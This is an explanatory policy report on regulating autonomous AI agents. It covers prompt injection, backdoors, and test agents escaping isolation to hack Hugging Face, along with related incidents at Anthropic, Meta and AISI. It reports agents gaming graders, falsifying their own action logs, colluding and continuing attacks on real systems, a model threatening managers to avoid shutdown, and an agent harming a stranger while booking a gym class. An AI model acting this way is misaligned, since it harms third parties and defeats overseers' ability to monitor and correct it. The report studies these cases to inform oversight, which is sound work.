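# Government oversight of autonomous AI agents and the regulatory tools for agent security

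## AI agents, their security risks and the forms oversight can take

An AI agent is an AI model given software, tools and permissions that let it plan and take actions with lasting effects outside itself. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers and handle purchases. Individuals use them to read mail, book travel and keep calendars. An agent acts through real accounts and computer systems, so its failures can harm people who have never used one. Governments have so far responded with voluntary agreements, technical guidance and laws that mostly predate the widespread use of agents. Supporters of binding rules say companies should not be the only judges of their own safety. Opponents say such rules would slow a useful technology and be hard to enforce.

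### What counts as an agent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. In January 2026, CAISI issued its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to gather advice from industry and researchers. Under its working definition, an agent system consists of at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software", which gives the model tools for taking a range of discretionary actions. Some systems contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them, and some run with little or no human oversight.

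CAISI then limited its questions to systems whose actions can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". Sending an email, deleting a file or making a payment meets that test, but showing a draft on a screen does not. CAISI therefore excluded chatbots and systems that look up documents before answering, unless they also act autonomously. The test depends on what a system can do, regardless of how capable its model is, so the same model could be covered when used in an agent and excluded when used in a chatbot.

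Suppose a person gives an AI agent access to a mailbox and a payment account and asks it to handle the household bills. A chatbot could explain a bill or draft a complaint about it, but the person would decide what to do next. The agent opens the mail, finds the bill, compares it with earlier ones, pays it and files the receipt, perhaps every month without further instruction. A bank standing order also pays without supervision, but it sends a fixed sum to a fixed payee on a fixed date. The agent is given only a goal and works out the steps as it goes, depending on what it reads.

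In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom similarly distinguish agents by their pursuit of loosely specified objectives, their autonomy and their long-term plans. They also warn that an agent may take different actions in response to identical prompts, which makes its behaviour harder to reproduce and check than that of conventional software.

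Memory and tools also change the security problem. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, contrasts agents with a plain language model, which takes one input and returns one output, so filters at both ends can cover the exchange. With an agent, harm can arise from a combination of individually authorised actions. Permission to read mail and permission to pay bills may each seem harmless, but a stranger's email could cause an agent with both to send away the owner's money. Chu adds that malicious text can enter an agent's memory in one session and influence an unrelated session weeks later.

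### Hijacking, misuse and misaligned action

An attacker may hijack an agent, a person may misuse it, or the agent may take a harmful action that nobody wanted. In the household example, the bank statement could show the same payment in all three cases, made by the assistant with valid credentials, but a different rule might have prevented it in each case.

The best-known way to hijack an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, an attacker might email the owner of an AI assistant something that resembles an invoice from the electricity company. A line in the message, possibly in white text on a white background, says that the company's bank details have changed and tells the assistant to pay a new account at once. When the assistant opens the message in its ordinary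 work, the planted line enters the model's input alongside the owner's request, and the model has no fully reliable way to separate instructions from other content. If the assistant follows the line, the attacker gets the money without learning a password.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest that measured how often such attacks work. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 of the most capable models of the time and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%). Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some attack strategies worked across model families. Newer models have since replaced both of these, and the participants were trying hard to break them, so the figures don't predict losses in daily use. Still, sending thousands of emails costs almost nothing, so an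 attacker could succeed repeatedly even at a rate of one in 200.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan held further rounds of a prompt-injection contest up to August 2026, in partnership with British and American government bodies and several large developers. The contest's scenarios include theft of private data, destruction of data and unintended payments.

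Attackers have also used prompt injection outside contests. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant whose makers used an automated Claude session to sort problem reports. The attack began with a prompt injection and ended with thousands of systems running a rogue copy of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, installed without the owner's consent and with full access to the machine.

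CAISI's request also covers attacks made before a model is deployed. An attacker can corrupt a model's training data or build in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. If it had a backdoor, the household assistant might pay bills correctly for a year, then misbehave when it received a message containing the trigger.

A security duty fits all these cases, though it would have to apply to more than one company. The developer can train a model to resist planted instructions and can guard the training data. Whoever sets up the assistant can restrict payments to known payees or require the owner's approval for payments to new accounts. The Australian guidance recommends both narrow permissions and human approval. In its example, a purchasing agent has broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker who compromises one minor tool connected to the agent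 inherits that access and can approve payments without triggering an alert.

**Misuse.** Now suppose the owner is the fraudster and tells the assistant to send false invoices to a thousand strangers. The agent is doing what its user wants, and nobody has broken into anything. Spending limits and approval steps achieve little because the owner controls them. Fraud law already applies to the owner. Any further rule would have to bind companies that can refuse or interrupt the service, for instance by requiring developers to cut off customers who make such requests or to train their models to decline them.

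In other guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that malicious actors were building AI models into their operations to automate reconnaissance and develop attack tools. CAISI nevertheless excluded the misuse of agents for cyberattacks from its request, and Chu likewise leaves human misuse to a separate literature. The exclusion makes sense for engineers who want to protect an agent from outsiders, because a criminal can still use a well-protected agent. A legislature concerned with the victims of misuse has less reason to exclude it.

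Hijacking and misuse are sometimes hard to tell apart. The Australian guidance describes an agent with permission to install security updates across a company's computers. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, which destroys evidence. This is misuse by a user, but the company could have prevented the damage with tighter permissions, because the employee had no right to delete the logs.

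**Misaligned action.** Finally, suppose an honest owner asks the assistant to get a table at a fully booked restaurant. The assistant finds a colleague's confirmation in the mailbox, uses its link to cancel the colleague's booking, and pays the deposit on the freed table. The owner never asked for that, and no attacker was involved. CAISI counts such conduct as a security risk in its own right when an uncompromised model pursues the wrong objective or exhibits specification gaming, which means meeting a goal literally but in a way that defeats its purpose. In an example from the Australian guidance, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart.

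In 2026, in a case similar to the restaurant one, a man in Australia asked his AI agent to book a gym class. The agent reserved classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, causing a small loss to a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, adds that the agent moved its user up one place on the list.

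Agents have behaved more alarmingly in experiments. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a test in which the developer Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to a simulated company's email. When the agent read that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Because the company was fictional, the test shows that a model can act this way but not how often one would. Misaligned actions also include simple mistakes, as when Claude ran an office vending machine for Anthropic and repeatedly sold metal cubes at a loss.

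No outsider caused the agent's action in the restaurant case, so defences against outsiders could not have prevented it, and there is no fraudster to prosecute. Suitable rules include testing by the developer before release, approval steps for actions that affect other people, a duty to report what went wrong, and compensation for the colleague who lost the table. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) identifies the central regulatory difficulty as actions that are undesired and unexpected and that would break a rule if a human took them. Regulation normally works through people who control what they do and answer for it, but an autonomous system can separate control from responsibility.

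### The parties, and internal use versus release

Several parties can be involved in a single action by an AI agent. The developer trains the model on which the agent runs. The deployer, a business or person, puts the agent to work and gives it access to systems and data, and the user gives it instructions. The deployer and user are often the same person at home but different people at work, where an employer deploys an agent that its staff or customers use. Suppliers provide the software that turns a model into an agent, the tools the agent uses, and the cloud computers on which it may run. A third party is someone who is harmed by an agent but neither built nor used it.

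The gym case shows how many people and organizations a single incident can involve. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* reports that the agent, OpenClaw running on Anthropic's Claude, exploited a flaw in the booking system. Anthropic was therefore the developer, and the contributors to OpenClaw supplied the agent software. The man was both deployer and user, and the customer who lost a place was the third party. The operator of the booking system was also involved because its software contained the flaw.

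Gardhouse and colleagues point out that developers generally have more technical expertise, while those further down the supply chain know what the agent is for and where it will operate. A developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once somebody has connected the model to particular tools. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this leaves a gap when a deployer links systems from several suppliers into one agent, because the linked systems as a whole have no provider as the Act defines the term.

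Such chains also complicate attribution, or establishing which agent, and which developer or deployer behind it, caused an event. The Australian guidance describes payments that pass through separate planning, retrieval and execution agents. Each agent keeps only part of the record, so investigators may struggle to find the component or design choice that caused an error.

The parties involved also depend on when the harm occurs. A model is released when it becomes available to customers or the public. Internal use means the developer runs the model inside the company, including in training and tests, before or after release. Internal use may involve no outside deployer or user, but it can still harm a third party. In July 2026, for example, agents under test at OpenAI, running partly on an unreleased model, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A rule that takes effect only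 when a company offers a model to customers does not cover internal use.

### The tools of oversight

Governments have six main tools, which they can combine. The tools differ in when they take effect and in who finds out whether a company has complied.

| Tool | What it involves | Before or after harm | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A company promises certain conduct | Before | The company, unless it agrees to an outside check |
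| Technical standard | Experts set out good practice in detail | Before | Companies themselves, or auditors and customers who insist on the standard |
| Binding security duty | The law requires safeguards | Before, with penalties for a breach | A regulator |
| Reporting duty | A company must notify the government of specified incidents | After an incident, in time to help prevent another | The agency that receives the reports |
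| Pre-release approval | A government body must permit a release, or may stop it | Before | The approving body |
| Liability | A responsible party pays for harm | After, though the prospect of paying can encourage care beforehand | A court, once an injured person sues |

The main American example of a voluntary commitment is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", or White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Wheeler (2026) observes in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. On technical standards, CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to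 report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Laws of this kind usually define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it.

Liability takes two main forms. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the harm came from a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the responsible party pays even if it took reasonable care. In the case of the colleague who lost the restaurant table, how carefully the developer had tested the assistant would matter under negligence but not under strict liability.

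Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found that respondents to CAISI's request widely agreed that agents pose new security threats and that established cybersecurity practice remains relevant but needs adapting. Respondents suggested that the government offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards. CAISI had asked what support the government could offer, so these suggestions are poor evidence of what respondents thought about compulsory measures.

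The EU AI Act combines several of these tools. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how it bans some uses of AI and requires high-risk systems to be assessed before they reach the market. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice, which gives them a legal presumption that they have met the corresponding duties. National market authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but its most demanding requirements apply only to those that also qualify as high-risk. The EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

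## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software, and were looking for ways to cheat. They exploited previously unknown flaws to escape an environment that OpenAI had built to keep them off the internet. The intrusion was a misaligned action during internal use, and its main victim, Hugging Face, had no part in the test.

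### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave messages for one another and reach the internet without permission | One OpenAI team, by late May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test run need not be stopped | OpenAI's on-call staff |
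| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's security team |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party | The public and the police |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI |
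| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its part | The public |

According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff who answered the alert on 27 June traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages on an improvised message board and probing the internal network. This finding evidently did not reach the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July, who did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their staff fixed the flaw they had found, withdrew the agents' credentials and told the maker of the affected software, but agents were back on the internet early on 8 July. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals should have prompted an earlier response.

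Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring but could not tell whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack run entirely by an autonomous agent system using an unidentified model. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

After attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents turned to the company's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster. Their activity there alerted OpenAI on 19 July. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Until the companies compared this evidence, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had harmed anyone.

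California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, because it fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Hugging Face told the police, although it is unclear whether an attack that no person ordered is a crime.

OpenAI's first public account was short. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it corrected the impression this gave, explaining that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. In the meantime, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) had quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted the company to share far more so that others could learn from the case. For several weeks the fullest account came from Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) noted that Hugging Face published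 a 23-page report in late July, to which OpenAI contributed, while OpenAI's own update had seven bullet points.

### The number of agents and the damage

Figures for the size of the attack differ because they measure different things. The outside investigators whose work is described below estimate that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, that about 1,200 of them used the message board, and that about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their figure of 533 covers only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of those took part, and later arrivals account for the rest of the 700. Hugging Face's figure of more than 17,000 refers to recorded actions. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

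The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They took credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private test data from a user's account and placed some private data in public datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, or with the software it distributes. It still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI said the agents had also used accounts on four other services, one of them to relay traffic and another to store data.

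Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with other companies' commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI had switched off comparable filters for the agents that carried out the attack.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

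OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. METR tests the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood works on methods for keeping them under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents the results in 91 pages.

The investigators read the agents' messages and their chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated checker would examine how they got the answers. They went into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about this checker. OpenAI was not using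 one, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

This differs from OpenAI's explanation in July that the agents were trying to steal test solutions. The investigators also found that motive but judged it less important. OpenAI's August account likewise describes agents that continued the attack for days after finding the correct answer.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed another's proposal to email the owner of a private dataset. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did. Some agents wrote that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it.

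Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, making about 7% of the transcripts show a false command or result. Every example the investigators found was a small trial, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated checker and very little about deceiving people. The finding still matters for oversight because a regulator or court investigating an agent would depend on such records.

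Wijk and colleagues disclosed several limits of their work. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from removals noted in the text. They also acknowledge that they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in when they made editorial decisions.

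OpenAI had limited the study period to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the activity in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it investigated or how it planned to prevent a repeat. The report therefore gives independent evidence about the agents but very little about the company. The public has only OpenAI's account of why staff did not act on the warnings, and OpenAI was still reviewing that question in August.

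### Other intrusions during tests

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic found all three incidents on 24 July, the day after it began looking, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

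A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, had left these models connected to the internet, so they did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, and they at first took the real systems they found to be part of the exercise.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but carried on. It obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet was real, persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, and published the package. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security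 company whose credentials the model then used. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This reasonably explains how the models reached the internet, but it is a weaker explanation of why Opus 4.7 kept going.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. According to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), Irregular had again left a model connected to the internet by mistake, and the model hacked another company. Huo (2026) reported for NPR that Meta's statement was brief and vague, and that the model had not broken out of its test environment. On 7 August, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive with concerns about how the company contained and monitored its models,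 and how it decided to reduce their safeguards for tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, had similar trouble during a cybersecurity test it ran from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's admission. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) states that the attempts failed and that AISI knew of no resulting harm. AISI had not expected behaviour this severe, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

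### A management failure or a warning shot

Analysts at the security company Recorded Future regard the intrusion as a failure of company management rather than a new kind of threat. Much of the evidence for that view comes from OpenAI. OpenAI deliberately ran the tests without its customer safeguards so that it could measure everything the models could do. It already had a system for monitoring models' chains of thought but did not apply it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI refined its monitors after studying the incident. In a separate later test, the instructions and software used in ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

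OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot". Its agents took dangerous actions that no human had directed and defeated an isolation system that the company had tested beforehand. Hundreds of them pooled their work, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. One of the outside investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, also called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. The investigator thought that better management would have stopped these agents, but that more capable ones will leave less room for mistakes.

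Both accounts fit the evidence. Missed alerts and faulty test environments are familiar problems, but they are more dangerous when the software under test can try to escape and attack third parties. Calling the intrusion a management failure doesn't weaken the case for regulation, because the law can more easily require a company to monitor its tests and act on alerts than require a model to behave well.

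The cases are much weaker evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because all the tests asked models to hack something and ran with reduced safeguards. The proportion of affected runs ranged from about one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review to one in 12 in AISI's test, which deliberately allowed internet access. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. Disclosures from Meta and AISI followed within a week. By then, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, though probably few were on this scale.

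Opponents of new rules can point out that OpenAI disclosed the intrusion two days after its alert, gave outsiders access and paused some training, and that Anthropic examined its own records without a legal order. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Supporters can reply that OpenAI had warnings for about six weeks before the intrusion, and that Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about three months. A law that applied only when a model was released would also not have covered the research prototype behind most of the attack.

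## Voluntary commitments and the argument that they fall short

The US government responded to the summer's intrusions with a voluntary agreement instead of a law. Six technology companies signed the White House accord with President Trump in late September, promising to monitor their models, hire outside auditors and have their boards oversee the results. Supporters of binding rules argue that companies will abandon such promises when they become expensive to keep.

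### How a voluntary commitment works

A company may write a voluntary commitment alone or sign one with its competitors. It usually judges for itself whether it has kept the commitment, and it can change the commitment later.

Some commitments give outsiders a role. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a scheme that Trump created about a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. Under it, developers can give national security agencies early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Companies can decline to take part, and the agencies cannot approve or block a launch.

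Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no fine. A company that does so risks bad publicity and the loss of customers, investors or staff, but only if somebody notices the breach and cares. Consumer law against deceptive statements may also apply if the company advertised the commitment, although a vaguely worded commitment is hard to break.

Companies can adopt and revise voluntary commitments much faster than a legislature can pass a law. These commitments can also serve as a first draft of legislation. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, companies' safety frameworks provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

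### The White House accord

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord's four points, or "layers of controls and audits". The companies set dates for them in December.

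| Layer | What each company promises | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checks | To have a team confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
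| Outside audit | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | To have an independent committee of directors receive reports and see that staff fix any problems | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Because the companies promise to monitor models during training, the accord covers internal use, which a law that applies only at release would miss.

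The accord has no enforcer, however. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could catch people who use models for harm (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Catching those people is a different task from checking whether developers have kept their commitments.

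Suppose an auditor finds that a company switched off monitoring during a risky test. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure staff correct it. If the committee does nothing, no outside body has the power to step in. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the audit or show it to the government.

The December dates came from a meeting between the companies and a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still calls the accord "nonbinding". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the 31 December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the audit has not begun.

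The task force has also pressured companies in ways the accord does not mention. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that in October it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces the task force's first action to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

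In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves other questions unanswered. The timing supports this view, since the companies agreed on dates about nine weeks after signing, while Congress was at an impasse. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered an earlier congressional task force's AI proposals "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. A detailed statute could go out of date in the same way.

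Those involved disagree about what should follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The argument for government oversight

The argument that promises are not enough has four premises:

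- Third parties bear much of the harm that agents cause, so a company can save money on safety while others pay for the consequences.
- Most of the evidence about a model's safety is inside the company, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has kept a promise.
- Competition punishes a company that is more careful than its rivals.
- A company can withdraw a promise once it becomes inconvenient.

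Together these premises imply that a promise is weakest when keeping it is expensive and breaking it is hard to detect. They don't show that a government would do better, since an agency can also lack information or change its mind. The premises also support different remedies. For example, liability could make companies pay for harm to third parties, while a reporting duty could reveal hidden evidence.

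### Harm to third parties

The recent intrusions support the claim that outsiders bear much of the harm. Hugging Face had to clean up after another company's test. According to Mascellino, by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without authorisation, one more than in its July review. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, said that frontier developers make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people".

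The company does bear some of the cost. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the plaintiffs allege a breach of California's computer-fraud law. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Business customers also have reason to avoid an unsafe supplier, because they connect agents to their own data and accounts. Huang made a similar point when he said "Safety is how trust is earned" at the White House.

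Investors had not abandoned OpenAI, however. Basu reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, ten weeks after admitting its part in the intrusion. Investors might have valued it more highly without the intrusion, so these figures don't show that they ignored it, but they do suggest that any financial harm to the company was bearable.

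Customers and investors also respond mainly to risks that affect them. The gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list had no contract with the agent's developer and owned no shares in it. People in that position depend on the law or the company's goodwill. Liability could correct a company's incentives only to the extent that victims can identify the responsible company and prove their case.

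### Evidence that only the company sees

OpenAI's own account of the intrusion left out the safety warnings that preceded it. On the day of the White House meeting, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed these warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball, the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing of models. The public learned of the warnings from the newspaper because the outside investigators OpenAI invited in had not examined its management.

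Most makers of agents publish little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used, general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For each agent, it searched public documents for 45 pieces of information, eight of which concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 were empty.

Documents for half of the 30 agents referred to a safety framework. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a system card (a document that sets out a system's risks and test results) for the agent itself and not just the underlying model. Disclosure was better on some practical matters. For example, 18 agents had a programme through which outsiders could report security flaws.

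These counts measure disclosure, not how safe the agents are. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so a company with an empty entry may have run good tests and kept the results private. They also recorded only information specific to the agent, which excludes safety work that a developer has published about the underlying model. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and only four companies offered substantive comments.

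The large developers generally disclosed the most. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety entries, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in only one. This partly supports the case for self-regulation, because the companies building the most capable models already publish more than others without being ordered to. But the White House accord is limited because Perplexity and HubSpot, which make agents on the Index, did not sign it. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, operated with very little human involvement, yet the researchers found no published safety evaluation or outside testing of it.

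Almost all the agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so audits of those three companies could improve the models behind many products. Staufer and colleagues argue, however, that safety also depends on an agent's planning, memory and tools, which an audit of the model could miss. They conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that "structured requirements may be needed". Their findings support mandatory disclosure more strongly than they support government approval of each product.

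OpenAI's disclosures after the intrusion are the best evidence against the argument that voluntary commitments fall short. OpenAI might have been less candid under a law if its lawyers had told it to disclose only the minimum. But OpenAI chose when to speak and which questions the investigators could study.

Government access would not solve the problem without people who can interpret the evidence. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, describes an "imbalance of power" in which governments lack developers' technical expertise and knowledge of the models. Trump drew the opposite lesson from the same difficulty, telling reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models". The accord relies on private auditors to supply the missing expertise, so its effectiveness depends heavily on their skill and independence.

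### Competition and the careful company

A company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. That risk gives it a reason to cut its own tests short, even when every company would prefer a slower pace. In a statement signed in July 2026, senior employees at several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

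OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had been expected to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks during testing.

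No regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop, and the model was reportedly much better than earlier ones at working without human help. The decision therefore shows that a leading company can give up a valuable release for safety reasons, even in a competitive market.

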